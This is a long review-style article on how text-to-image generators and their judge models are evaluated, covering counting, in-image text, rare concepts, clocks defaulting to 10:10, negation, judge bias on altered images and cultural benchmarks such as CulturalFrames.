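The range of generators tested probably explains much of the rest. Hu and colleagues tested everything from small open models that complete 1% of the tasks to the best commercial ones. Across that range, better-funded and newer generators tend to draw prettier pictures and follow prompts more closely, so almost any two measures of quality would agree. Ban and colleagues compared only commercial systems, which are closer in quality, so differences in taste can more easily change the ranking. Even in the GenOlympiad data, Nano Banana Pro came first among the image generators but only around the middle of the rankings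 in the three arenas.

So votes can be used to tell a good generator from a bad one, but they are a poor way to judge which of two good generators follows prompts more closely. This fits the earlier evidence that taste affects how people rank images of faces.

Training experiments are a more direct test because they show how optimizing for preference alone affects adherence. Ban and colleagues trained two open generators with HPSv3, the preference model that gave higher scores to images that ignored requests for ugliness. On Arena-T2I Hard, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium fell from 32.8% to 28.1%, while FLUX.1-dev rose from 44.6% to 46.8%, so preference training can evidently raise or lower adherence. Training with a different preference model combined with checklist rewards improved both generators, Stable Diffusion to 40.5% and FLUX to 52.9%.

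### What generators get wrong

Leading generators still fail at large exact counts. One of Hu and colleagues' example prompts asks for exactly 37 red candies on a wooden table, each clearly separate, with nothing else in the picture. GPT-Image-2 and Seedream both failed. The prompt gives the number directly, so a rewriter can do little except repeat it. Liang and colleagues also found that counting and leaving out things the prompt excludes were the two weakest abilities across all the generators they tested.

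Simple spatial relations have become much easier for image generators. GPT-Image-2 correctly drew a still life of eight objects with eight relations between them, including a red cup to the left of a blue book and a pink eraser inside a white bowl. Hu and colleagues list that prompt as an example of a task that is too easy. In 2025, Wei and colleagues still found that most generators handled colors and textures well but lost many points on positions and comparisons.

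The spatial tasks that remain difficult require showing one scene consistently from more than one angle. In another example, the image must show a bottle of shower gel in front of a bathroom mirror, hiding a bunch of keys that are visible only in the reflection. The mirror must also show the back of the bottle and a reversed clock reading 11:07:47. GPT-Image-2 and Seedream failed this task too. GPT-6 Astra, which draws by code, still passed only 26.7% of the spatial tasks.

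Image generators put attributes on the wrong object when a prompt has several similar subjects. Liang and colleagues asked for five mariachi musicians, each with a different instrument, including a gold trumpet and a white guitar. GPT-Image-2 and Seedream 4.5 gave instruments to the wrong musicians or left some out.

Another of their examples is less convincing. They asked GPT-Image-2 for a white tennis ball, it drew the usual yellow-green one, and they concluded that its knowledge of tennis balls overrode the instruction. But the same prompt also asked for visible "yellow felt fibers", so a person might have drawn a yellow ball too.

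Scores for text inside images depend heavily on how strictly the evaluator checks the text. On the Arena-T2I Hard prompts that are mainly about text, Gemini 3 Pro Image met 90.6% of the requirements, its highest share in any category, while Hunyuan Image 3.0 met 47.1%. WeGenBench uses a much stricter measure, the share of requested pieces of text that appear exactly as written. GPT-Image-2, Seedream 4.5 and Nano Banana 2 scored 55% to 59% on that measure.

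Some of those failures are probably errors by the software that reads the image. It may split one line of text into two, and the exact match then fails even if every letter is right. Fifteen of the 18 systems and settings scored between 50% and 59%, although they differ widely on the other text measures, which suggests a limit in the measuring tool.

Wei and colleagues use a more forgiving measure, which pairs each requested word with the most similar word in the image:

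GNED = (total edit distance of the paired words + |*m* − *n*|) ÷ max(*m*, *n*)

Here *m* is the number of words requested and *n* is the number found. The edit distance of a pair is the share of letters that would have to change for the two words to match, so it is 0 for a perfect match. In a picture of a teacup and cake that was supposed to include seven words, GPT-4o drew six correctly but left out "cake". Its score is (0 + 1) ÷ 7, or 0.14, where 0 is perfect. One misspelled letter would raise the score much less than a missing word.

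Unrequested text is a bigger problem for some generators than misspelling. GPT-Image-2 produced about 85% of the requested characters on WeGenBench, but only 52% of the characters in its images matched the request. Automatic prompt enhancement probably accounts for many of the extra characters, and users may have wanted some of them. If a prompt asks for an app's home screen and specifies two labels, a screen with only those two would look unfinished, yet the measure penalizes every other word.

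An image generator that renders text well in one language may do so poorly in another. On UniGenBench++, Nano Banana met 75.2% of the text requirements for short English prompts but only 12.1% for the Chinese versions. Seedream 4.0 met 94.0% in both languages.

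## Unusual objects and requests that contradict expectation

Some requests are short and clear but ask for something untypical, and generators often produce the typical thing instead. These requests come in four kinds:

| Kind of request | Example | Typical fallback |
|---|---|---|
| A rare object | An animal that few people photograph | Something more common |
| A rare combination of familiar things | A furry frog | An ordinary frog |
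| A scene contrary to fact | A losing team celebrates | The winners celebrate |
| An instruction that reverses a habit from training | Ten tips with no list and no paragraph breaks | A bulleted list |

### Rare objects and rare combinations

Image collections gathered from the web contain many pictures of some things and very few of others. *Generating Images of Rare Concepts Using Pre-Trained Diffusion Models* attributes part of generators' trouble with uncommon objects to this imbalance. When the researchers used a small set of reference images to choose the noise that an image starts from, the generator drew the rare objects correctly. It had evidently learned what they look like but seldom produced them from noise chosen at random. The same generators also had trouble with the palms of hands, which are not rare, so scarcity can't be the only cause.

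A generator may fall back on an image that has nothing to do with the request. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) found that prompts unrelated to each other led two versions of Midjourney to produce nearly the same stock picture, such as a woman with a bird in place of a hat. Asking for another style changed the look of the picture but not its subject.

When a prompt asks for a rare combination, the generator has seen many examples of each part but almost never the two together. *RADIANCE* (2026) gives the example of a dolphin with thorns. As the generator turns noise into a picture, the ordinary dolphin has far more influence than the thorns, which may disappear. The paper calls this "prior dominance".

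*Rare-to-Frequent* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of rarity by asking Stable Diffusion 3.0 for flower-patterned animals. The pictures were less accurate for animals that appeared less often in a large public collection of training images. This result alone doesn't show whether the generator had trouble drawing the rarer animals or combining them with the pattern. But accuracy recovered when the researchers used the prompt "flower-patterned bear" for a few early steps and then switched back to the original animal. The generator could therefore draw both the pattern and the animal, and had trouble only with combining them.

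Their method, R2F, automates this with a language model, which finds a more common substitute (a furry dog for a furry frog) and estimates how much visual detail the rare feature needs, from 1 to 5. The generator then alternates between the original and substitute prompts for the first 10% of its steps at level 1 and the first 80% at level 5, because shapes form early and textures form late. R2F raised accuracy by up to 28.1 percentage points over existing generators.

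Park and colleagues also explain mathematically why a substitute could help. They describe an image with two numbers, one for its furriness and one for the kind of animal, and treat the correct images of a furry frog as a bell curve centered at (0, 0) with a spread of 1 in each direction. The generator has seen few furry frogs, so its own curve has a spread of 20 in furriness. Its curve for a furry dog is accurate and lies 10 units away in the animal direction. A diffusion model follows a "score" that points towards more probable images, and the two scores can be mixed:

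mixed score = α × score(furry frog) + (1 − α) × score(furry dog)

With α = 0.8, the mixture is another bell curve. Its spread in furriness is 1 ÷ √(0.8/20² + 0.2), or about 2.2, and its center has moved 2 units towards the dog. The mixture's Wasserstein distance from the correct curve, a measure of how far apart the two distributions are, is √((2.2 − 1)² + 2²), or about 2.3, compared with 19 for the generator's original curve.

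Under this model, lack of experience makes the output random. That would explain frogs with any amount of fur, but not why so many have none, which prior dominance explains better.

*Rare-to-Frequent* also introduced RareBench, which has 40 prompts in each of eight categories. Five categories cover single objects and three cover several objects together. *Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer* (2025) improved the results of Stable Diffusion 3.0 and FLUX in every category, according to both GPT-4o and human raters. As the title suggests, the researchers think these generators already had the ability to depict rare concepts. *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026) still uses RareBench, mainly with Stable Diffusion 3.5. All these generators date from 2024, so the results are poor evidence about the leading systems of 2026.

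### Clocks that show ten past ten

A clock at 6:50 is ordinary in life but rare in advertisements, which have shown watches at 10:10 for decades. If generators learn from such photographs, it matters how rare something is in pictures, not how rare it is in life. *It's Always 10:10* (Cazzaniga, 2026) measured this default to 10:10 in October 2026. The full wine glass is another well-known case, but clocks are easier to grade because the angles of the hands are either right or wrong.

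Each image had to contain three identical clocks showing 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. These are the results for 20 current generators:

| What the request included | All three clocks right | All three at 10:10 |
|---|---|---|
| No times | | 69% |
| The times in digits | 34% | 21% |
| The position of each hand in words | 30% | 18% |
| The same words and a drawn diagram | 75% | 2% |

(Two of the generators couldn't accept a diagram, so the last row covers 18.)

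The averages hide large differences. Cazzaniga repeated the test on a second platform, with 18 images per generator for each type of request:

| Generator | Dials at 10:10 with no time given (of 54) | Images right with digits (of 18) | Images right with a diagram (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 2.5 Sunburst | 8 | 18 | 18 |
| Seedream 5 Pro | 46 | 18 | 18 |
| Nano Banana 2.1 | 46 | 16 | 18 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 42 | 9 | 13 |
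| Nano Banana Pro | 54 | 3 | 8 |
| Flux.3 Image | 53 | 0 | 8 |
| Ideogram 4.5 | 2 | 0 | 17 |

Some 2026 generators can reliably draw a clock showing the requested time, but Nano Banana Pro, the best image generator on GenOlympiad, cannot. A strong default doesn't prevent a generator from following instructions. Seedream 5 Pro usually drew 10:10 when it had a free choice, but it correctly drew all the times that prompts requested. Ideogram 4.5 hardly ever drew 10:10, yet it got no image right when the prompt gave the time in digits. It could copy the positions of the hands from a diagram, so its trouble is in turning a written time into those positions.

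In an earlier trial, six images showed the requested time in digits on the dial, for example in the date window, but the hands still pointed to 10:10.

*Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026) also found that clocks drawn by several generators clustered around 10:10, whatever time the prompt requested. Advertising is a plausible explanation, but neither study tested it by tracing the pattern to particular training images.

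### Scenes contrary to fact

The counterfactual prompts in GenOlympiad give an unusual rule that the picture must follow. One describes a novelty compass whose red needle points south. The noon sun marks south, so the needle must point at the sun, but generators tend to draw it pointing away, as on a normal compass. Another describes a results board that reads Swifts 1–1 Otters and Otters 2–0 Badgers. By local tradition, the bottom team's captain celebrates and the top team's substitutes despair. The Badgers have no points, so their captain, in purple, should have both arms in the air, but generators tend to draw the winners celebrating.

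These are the strict scores, which count only tasks that a system completed in full:

| System | Counterfactual tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, drawing by code | 38.4 | 40.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, drawing by code | 32.2 | 37.5 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 27.8 | 23.9 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 24.1 | 15.1 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 23.0 | 14.9 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 14.0 | 10.2 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 13.4 | 12.4 |

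Image generators may not be better at contradictions of fact than at other hard tasks. Nano Banana Pro's 3.9-point gap could easily be noise, because its counterfactual score has a standard error of nearly 5 points if the 801 tasks are spread evenly over the nine kinds. GPT-Image-2.5's score fell from 23.0 to 18.4 when Hu and colleagues ran the test again.

The larger gaps don't support the conclusion either, because the researchers threw out tasks that their trial generators did easily. Even if generators could handle most counterfactual scenes, only the hard ones would remain in the test. The average for each kind of task therefore doesn't show how hard such requests are in general. Generators can handle some contradictions of fact. One rejected prompt asked for a mirror that reverses the left-to-right order of four objects on a counter, which a real mirror doesn't do, and both GPT-Image-2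 and Seedream drew it correctly.

Many of the surviving tasks also combine the unusual rule with other difficulties. The football scene requires working out a league table, so a generator might fail it even if the winners were supposed to celebrate. When GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts, GPT-Image-2.5's counterfactual score rose from 23.0 to 33.0, so some of its failures probably came from difficulty working out what to draw.

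Hu and colleagues' instructions for writing tasks include a good test, which is to make the unusual rule normal again and see whether the task is still hard. Comparing scores on such pairs of prompts would show how much the contradiction itself lowers performance.

### Cups that should not be red

Captions mostly describe what is in a picture, so generators probably learn to treat every word as something to draw. That would make it harder for them to follow prompts that specify what to leave out. In *NegT2IBench*, Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026) measured how much worse generators do on such prompts, using matched pairs such as "a red cup" and "a non-red cup". The cup had to appear in both cases, so a generator couldn't succeed by omitting it.

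Eleven open generators made 211,200 images. When the prompt contained a single statement about color, they succeeded 85.0% of the time if it asked for the color and 31.3% if it ruled the color out. The second figure is surprisingly low, because the benchmark uses ten colors and a generator choosing among them at random would avoid any given color 90% of the time. Real objects don't come in ten equally common colors, so a plain prompt for "a cup" would be a better baseline, which the researchers leave to future work. Still, mentioning red seems to make a red cup more likely, even when the prompt says "non-red".

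Success fell less for other requirements, by 17.0 points for materials and only from 45.8% to 43.2% for whether two objects were near each other. Over the whole benchmark, 41.5% of failed statements failed because the image showed exactly what the prompt had ruled out.

Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026), in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, included commercial generators. Their index is

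NSI = presence when the prompt asks for something − presence when the prompt rules it out

where automatic checkers score presence from 0 to 1. On identical prompts, GPT-Image-1.5 scored 0.093 and three open generators averaged 0.027. Those numbers look worse than they are. The open generators' presence scores averaged only about 0.64 even when the prompt asked for the thing, so their average could not have exceeded that.

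The human results are easier to interpret. Annotators still saw the unwanted thing in 87.3% of images by FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image-2512, two of the open generators. The human study didn't cover the commercial generators, so their failure rate is uncertain. But WeGenBench, which tested newer commercial systems, also found that leaving things out was one of generators' weakest abilities.

Wording made some difference to FLUX.2's index, which was 0.058 when the prompt used an opposite, such as "dirty" for "clean", and 0.027 when it used "no" or "not". A user who wants a desk without a lamp may get a better result by asking for a bare desk.

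### Instructions that reverse a habit

Developers train language models on sample answers that are correct, tidy and well formatted. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reverses eight such conventions. Its 1,012 questions, half English and half Chinese, ask for things like code without comments, sentences with a set number of typos, or answers to ten easy questions of which only five may be right. One type of question contains a flaw that the model should point out. For example, two workshops assemble 36 and 40 televisions a day, and the model must choose their total for 20 days from 1,516, 1,517, 1,518 and 1,519, although the correct total is 1,520.

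Judge models graded the answers. These are some of the English scores, in percent:

| Model | All types | Flawed questions | Unusual formats | Deliberate errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, high effort | 75.7 | 56.7 | 68.4 | 78.9 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 73.7 | 60.0 | 72.7 | 75.3 |
| Claude 4 Opus, reasoning | 67.2 | 29.6 | 47.5 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3 235B, reasoning | 54.2 | 5.9 | 57.9 | 58.4 |
| Qwen3 235B, no reasoning | 40.3 | 34.8 | 21.7 | 21.9 |
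| DeepSeek V3.1 | 34.4 | 17.8 | 30.3 | 0.0 |

The researchers conclude that reasoning helps a model override its habits. This held for most types of task, but on flawed questions the reasoning version of Qwen3 235B did far worse than the ordinary version. The same happened in Chinese and with the smaller Qwen3 30B. Perhaps a model that reasons at length is more likely to produce a justification for one of the wrong options.

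Low scores don't prove that habit is the cause, because some of these tasks are hard in other ways. One prompt wants three sentences with exactly one, two and three typos, which requires careful counting. Better evidence comes from Farajidizaji and Raina's experiment with perverse instructions, in which the smallest model nearly always kept giving correct answers to reading questions and the largest rarely did. So the habit is real, but larger models can overcome it. (IFBench's requirements are a different test, as they are unfamiliar but mostly don't oppose a habit.)

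Newer models still show the effect, though less strongly. In Harness-IF, every coding agent did somewhat worse on rules that went against its default behavior.

*Inverse IFEval* compares its artificial test to an IQ test, which is not meant to represent daily life. However, requests for prose without bullet points are fairly common.

### Judge models on atypical images

A judge model is trained on data similar to the generator's, and may mistake an unusual object for a typical one. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on altered versions of familiar things, such as a five-legged dog or a shoe logo with an extra stripe. The models identified and counted perfectly on the original images. On the altered images, they counted correctly 17.05% of the time, and 75.7% of their answers would have been correct for the normal object. One of the five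 models was Gemini 2.5 Pro, the judge for UniGenBench++.

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid et al., 2026) repeated the idea with 16 newer models and 554 pairs of images. The models averaged 91.6% accuracy on normal images and 49.5% on altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on the normal images, with 96.9%, but only 47.5% on the altered ones. The two studies used different images, so part of the improvement since 2025 may come from easier ones.

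On altered images, 77% of the wrong answers were the usual count, so poor counting can't explain most of these errors. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question changed almost nothing, so the object's name wasn't responsible either. The models seem to recognize the object in the picture and then answer from memory.

A judge that expects the usual count can pass a wrong image. Suppose a generator is given a prompt for a horse and draws one with three legs. If the judge answers "four" to the checklist question about the number of legs, the image passes. In *CounterCount*, models gave the usual count for 64% to 67% of images with something missing, and a judge with that error rate would pass about two-thirds of three-legged horses. For images with something added, the rate was 22% to 36%.

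If the prompt asks for a horse with five legs, the same bias mostly lowers the generator's score instead. Suppose 30 of 100 images are correct. With the average accuracies from *CounterCount*, the judge would mark about 15 of those 30 as correct. It would also miscount about six of the 70 normal horses, but even if it counted five legs on all six, the reported success rate would be only about 21% instead of 30%. This loss grows as the generator gets better at drawing unusual things.

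Vision-language models tend to answer "yes" to yes/no questions, so asking "Does the horse have five legs?" can get an image of a normal horse accepted as correct. Alzahrani and colleagues avoided yes/no questions for this reason. Models also tend to give the usual answer, and when that answer is "yes", the two tendencies reinforce each other. When Vo and colleagues asked questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" about altered images, the models were right 25% of the time.

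Negated questions also reduce judge models' agreement with people. Elfatairy and colleagues had eight judge models check whether images met prompts such as "a non-wooden bench". Agreement (kappa) was 1 to 19 points lower when the question was "Is the bench non-wooden?" than when it was "Is the bench wooden?", for which the correct answer was "no".

### Checks that reduce the risk

The easiest precaution is to word questions neutrally and let a program compare the answers with the prompt. Cazzaniga did this with the clocks. Two AI models, which were not told the requested times, reported where each hand pointed, and a program decided whether the time was right. The two models' reports led to the same verdict on 96% of the dials in the main study. Both models could still have made the same mistakes, and nobody has yet checked a sample of the dials with matching verdicts by eye.

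Neutral wording isn't enough to stop a judge from answering from memory, since the models in *CounterCount* did so even with neutral questions. Telling them that some images had unrealistic counts raised accuracy on altered images by only 4.3 points. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted also added 4.3 points, and letting four of the models reason first added 3.8.

Making the judge locate each part is more promising. The boxes and lines drawn in GenOlympiad made its judge agree with people much more often. A judge that has to confirm a box around every leg is less likely to rely on how many legs horses usually have. However, that test covered many kinds of hard questions, not just those about unusual objects. An object detector doesn't need questions, but it can also be biased toward what usually appears in a scene, as when GenEval's detector labeled a toothbrush above a bus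 as a bird.

Hu and colleagues also warn against starting with a general question about whether the scene looks right, because the images that depict an unusual request most accurately tend to fail that test.

An evaluator can measure the remaining bias by giving the judge pairs of normal and altered images with known answers and counting wrong passes and wrong failures separately. People can supply those answers quickly. *CounterCount*'s annotators saw each image for only a few seconds, and their majority verdict was right on 97.5% of the altered images.

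## Cultural content

The prompt "a bride and groom exchanging vows at their Hindu wedding" states only a few requirements. Anyone who knows such weddings also expects a sacred fire and a priest. A checklist of exactly what the prompt states would have no item for the fire, so an image without a fire could get full marks.

Cultural prompts are harder to score than prompts about bicycles and cows, partly because someone who knows the culture has to add the items missing from the list. People who share a culture also often disagree about which items belong on the list and how much each omission matters.

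### CulturalFrames

The wedding prompt comes from *CULTURALFRAMES* (Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025), in which people judged stated and unstated requirements separately. The researchers started from the Cultural Atlas, an educational resource that describes customs by country. According to one entry, Indians greet the most senior person first and may touch an elder's feet. GPT-4o turned each passage into two short prompts, such as "Grandchildren touching grandfather's feet at an Indian temple." Three people from the country then reviewed each prompt, and the researchers kept it if at least two recognized the scene and felt it fitted their culture's values.

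This left 983 prompts about greetings, etiquette, family, religion and significant dates in ten countries. GPT-Image, Imagen 3, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Flux.1-dev each made one image per prompt, except that Imagen 3 blocked 290 prompts, mostly because of its policy on depicting children, and GPT-Image blocked five, for a total of 3,637 images. All four generators date from 2024 or 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the generators of late 2026.

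Three annotators rated each image, which gave 10,911 ratings. They had all been born in the relevant country, held its nationality and spent most of their childhood there. An image scored 1 if it matched the prompt completely, 0.5 if it matched partly and 0 if it didn't match. Annotators who gave less than 1 had to report whether the problem was with something explicit, something implicit or both.

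They gave less than 1 in 44% of cases:

| Problem reported | Share of ratings below 1 | Share of all ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit only | 50.3% | 22% |
| Implicit only | 31.2% | 14% |
| Both | 17.9% | 8% |

Adding the rows shows that explicit requirements contributed to 68% of the imperfect ratings and implicit ones to 49%, which are the study's most quoted figures. As shares of all ratings, these are about 30% and 22%.

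The abstract gives 68% and 49% as the average rates at which expectations "are missed", which is easy to misread. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (Ochieng, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a later paper, describes generators as missing 68% of explicit cases and 49% of implicit ones. That can't be right, because annotators found something wrong in only 44% of ratings.

Even the 44% includes images that were mostly right. On average, GPT-Image scored 0.85, Imagen 3 0.79, Stable Diffusion 0.66 and Flux 0.63.

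Explicit failures were more common, even though those requirements are in the prompt. Recognizing a stated object can take cultural knowledge too. For a prompt about families sharing dumplings at Chinese New Year, annotators complained that the food was baozi, which are filled buns. For another about children floating a Marzanna doll down a Polish river to end winter, the doll was missing.

These failures recurred across images for the same prompt. The researchers examined four images for each of 20 prompts with known problems, and in every case at least three of the four had the same problem.

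### Differences between countries

The table shows average scores from men and women in each country, using only images that both had rated. The last column shows what their comments were about.

| Country | Men | Women | Subject of comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 0.82 | 0.84 | About two-thirds explicit |
| Germany | 0.80 | 0.82 | About two-thirds explicit |
| South Africa | 0.84 | 0.77 | Evenly split |
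| Canada | 0.73 | 0.80 | About two-thirds explicit |
| India | 0.80 | 0.73 | Evenly split |
| Chile | 0.68 | 0.80 | Somewhat more implicit |
| Poland | 0.74 | 0.72 | About two-thirds explicit |
| Iran | 0.68 | 0.74 | Mostly implicit |
| China | 0.70 | 0.60 | Evenly split |
| Japan | 0.60 | 0.53 | Mostly implicit |

Nayak and colleagues conclude that generators increasingly miss implicit expectations in Asia and the Middle East. This is plausible for Japan, where scores were low and most comments concerned missing rituals, clothing or local settings. It is less certain as a general claim because each country's annotators rated only images of their own country. A low score could therefore mean worse images or stricter annotators. Annotators in Asian countries also tended to give lower marks for image quality, which suggests that strictness explains some of the difference.

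Annotators over 45 also gave lower scores than those aged 18 to 24, averaging 0.68 compared with 0.75. Japan's annotators were the oldest, with an average age of 44, but even its youngest group gave an average score of only 0.69. *Jury Duty* (2026), a study of how judge models handle cultural ambiguity, controlled for age by recruiting only annotators aged 24 to 30. This makes ratings easier to compare but excludes older people, who may be the most critical.

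### How far people and automatic scores agree

Annotators agreed little on how well images matched their prompts (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.32). Some saw the same fault but penalized it differently. Two Polish annotators objected that the food in one image wasn't proper pierogi, but one gave it 0 and the other 0.5.

Other annotators noticed different faults. For a traditional ceremony in South Africa's KwaZulu-Natal province, one annotator wrote that the men's dress should include animal hide, while another thought that neither the clothing nor the scenery resembled the province. A separate yes/no question for each requirement would reduce the first kind of disagreement, but it would help with the second only if someone had listed animal hide as a requirement.

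Of the automatic metrics, UnifiedReward, a model trained on human judgments of images, agreed best with people's ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.31. VIEScore, which prompts GPT-4o for a score and a reason, reached 0.30. TIFA did worse, probably because its questions cover only what the prompt states. CLIPScore did poorly throughout.

UnifiedReward correlated with people's ratings almost as well as those ratings correlated with each other (0.38), but a scorer could do better than 0.38. If each person's rating is the group's shared view plus independent noise, a scorer that matched the shared view exactly would correlate with any one person at about √0.38, or 0.62.

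VIEScore also gave different reasons for its scores than the annotators did. Four language models rated how well its explanations matched the annotators' complaints, and the average rating was 2.19 out of 5. Giving VIEScore the annotators' guidelines raised that average to 2.37 and the correlation between its scores and the annotators' to 0.32. The guidelines helped a little, but they can't supply knowledge that VIEScore lacks.

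Giving the judge the relevant facts may help more. *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (2026) tests generators on things they may not know. Annotators made sure that the prompt and saved search results were enough to answer every checklist item, and scores from the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had a rank correlation of 0.87 with human ratings. The comparison with CulturalFrames is loose because the researchers also removed ambiguous prompts, and because it is easier to look up what a particular object looks like than what a family would expect at a greeting.

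### A judge trained on CulturalFrames

Chang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling*, used the CulturalFrames ratings to train a judge. They paired images made from the same prompt and dropped the roughly 9% of pairs with close human scores, which left 3,323. A vision-language model with 4.2 billion parameters then learned to give the preferred image a higher score. For each pair, training reduces

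loss = −log σ(score of the preferred image − score of the other image)

where σ converts the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the preferred image scores much higher. A fixed instruction tells the model to consider family life, greetings, dining etiquette, religion and festivals. The model also looks back at an early, detailed representation of the image before it gives a score, so that small objects are less likely to get lost.

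The researchers kept 15% of the pairs, or about 500, for the final test:

| Judge | Picked the image people preferred |
|---|---|
| Chang and Chen's model | 83.5% |
| VQAScore | 76.8% |
| GPT-4o | 72.5% |
| CLIPScore | 52.6% |

The new model had an advantage because it had trained on ratings from the same study, for images by the same four generators. Chang and Chen acknowledge that the other judges had no such training and that the test leaves out close calls. If pairs from the same prompt were in both the training and test sets, the advantage would be even larger.

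The result also doesn't show how well the model detects unstated requirements, because some of the rejected images fail to meet stated ones. In one example, the prompt asked for a priest blessing herbs in a German church, and an annotator objected that the rejected image showed no church. Accuracy fell to 74.7% when the researchers removed the cultural instruction at test time. But the model had trained with that instruction, so this test doesn't show how well a model trained without it would do.

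### Dishes, landmarks and other objects

Earlier tests mostly used prompts that named a single cultural object. CUBE has 1,000 prompts about food, landmarks and art in eight countries. CultDiff has 1,500 prompts covering ten countries, with topics that include food and landmarks. According to Nayak and colleagues, neither assesses requirements that a prompt implies but doesn't state.

Annotators didn't agree more about named objects than about customs, even though objects look easier to judge. Agreement (alpha) on how well images matched their prompts ranged from 0.09 to 0.58 by country in CUBE, which covers named objects, and from 0.24 to 0.42 in CulturalFrames, which covers customs.

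*CuRe* (2025) concerns objects that are rare in training data. According to Ochieng and colleagues' summary, generators invent details for objects from the Global South, such as the Ethiopian jebena (a coffee pot), but reliably draw objects that appear more often on the web. Generators have the same problem with rare objects in general, but an object that is rare in the training data can be ordinary to millions of people.

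Sometimes a generator can draw the right cultural details but doesn't do so by default. *Where Culture Fades* (2025) gave generators bare nouns in different languages and found that many of the images showed no signs of the culture associated with the language. When the researchers adjusted certain neurons inside a generator, people judged its images more faithful to the culture, so some of the knowledge must already have been in the generator. CLIPScore barely changed, so a developer relying on it would have missed the improvement.

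Adding a country's name to the prompt is often not enough, especially for countries that appear less often in training data, according to *Culture-TRIP* (2025). Its method instead adds a description of what the object looks like.

Nayak and colleagues tried something similar with customs. They took the 20 lowest-scoring prompts from each country and had Gemini 2.5 Flash add details that generators often leave out, such as ritual objects, family members and the setting. When Flux made new images from the expanded prompts, the average VIEScore rose from 7.3 to 8.4. The gain is encouraging, but VIEScore agrees only weakly with human ratings of these images. The method also depends on the language model adding the right details.

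### Rubrics written with communities

That dependence also affects rubrics written by models. Johnson and colleagues compared such rubrics with ones based on workshops with three communities: ten blind or low-vision people in the UK, nine people from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala. Each group discussed two objects:

- The UK group discussed the guide cane and the braille notetaker, an electronic device for reading and writing braille.
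- The Tamil Nadu group discussed the pallanguzhi, a board game, and the mridangam, a drum.
- The Kerala group discussed the Kasavu saree, which is off-white with a gold border, and the Chundan Vallam, a racing snake boat.

Participants looked at generated images and real photographs, explained which ones could represent the object in public, and listed what mattered most. The researchers turned these answers into five to ten yes/no criteria per object and left out those that participants disputed, such as whether a guide cane may have red tape.

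All three groups cared about whether the object would work and whether viewers could confuse it with something else. For example, the guide cane's rubric rules out curved handles and wooden walking sticks. Participants associated walking sticks with sighted people and were disappointed to see them replace an object from their own culture.

GPT-4o's rubrics often described an object's general appearance correctly but omitted how people use it. Its rubric for the braille notetaker required a display for visual feedback, which a blind person cannot use. Its rubric for the mridangam left out the black circle on the drumhead, which affects the sound. For the Kasavu saree, however, GPT-4o's rubric was close to the community's.

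Some of the participants' choices were about how they wanted to be represented. Braille notetakers can have either a standard or a braille keyboard, so even perfect knowledge of the device wouldn't determine which one an image should show. The blind participants preferred images with braille keyboards, partly because these fit their campaign for more public investment in accessible technology.

To test the community rubrics, the researchers generated 50 images of each object with five generators from 2025 or earlier. A member of the team and GPT-4o each applied the rubrics, and an image passed only if it met every criterion. The last column gives a baseline, how often a judge that rejected every image would have agreed with the human.

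| Object | Passed by human | Passed by GPT-4o | Agreement | Agreement if all fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 44% | 84% | 60% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 20% | 82% | 92% |
| Pallanguzhi | 18% | 12% | 78% | 82% |
| Mridangam | 10% | 21% | 84% | 90% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 21% | 88% | 88% |
| Chundan Vallam | 0% | 17% | 83% | 100% |

GPT-4o's agreement ranged from 78% to 88%, but it beat the baseline only on the guide cane. It also passed 17% of the boat images, although none met the rubric. A developer relying on GPT-4o would conclude that generators sometimes draw this boat correctly.

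GPT-4o's accuracy varied widely between criteria. It agreed with the human 98% of the time on whether a cane was white, but only 43% on the shape of the boat's stern and 39% on whether braille cells were valid. It was often least reliable on the criteria participants considered most important. GPT-4o is an older model, and the researchers didn't try to improve its prompt, so a current model would probably do better.

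The rubrics matched the majority view of workshop participants on more than 80% of images. Participants had discussed these same images when the criteria were drawn up, so the match on new images might be lower. Participants disagreed with one another on 33% of the images.

### Stereotypes

An image can contain the right objects and still present a culture as a cliché. *Back to the Communities* (Kiden, Peter and colleagues, 2025) began as a plan to build a benchmark from a long list of cultural elements. Cultural experts in the project's workshops objected that no universal test could work, because what is appropriate depends on the context and on who is judging.

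So the researchers used small groups instead. For each of eight countries, a member of the team and about two other people from the same culture judged images that Gemini made for 13 prompts, such as a birthday party or a breakfast. Before seeing any images, each person wrote down what they expected. The group discussed the results afterwards.

The evaluators found stereotypes in nearly 75% of the 312 images, and considered about half of those demeaning. Images of Uganda showed grass-thatched huts even when the prompt named Kampala, the capital. An image of a birthday party in Ireland included leprechaun hats and shamrocks, as if for St Patrick's Day. In five of the eight groups, people complained that the images showed clothing from their culture that was too elaborate or out of date.

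In CulturalFrames, annotators found stereotypes in only 10% to 16% of each generator's images. The difference from Kiden and colleagues' result is probably due more to the method than to Gemini. Kiden and colleagues' evaluators saw three images for each prompt, which makes repetition obvious, and many of the prompts gave little more than a country and a subject. CulturalFrames annotators saw one image per generator, which Nayak and colleagues acknowledge makes stereotypes harder to identify.

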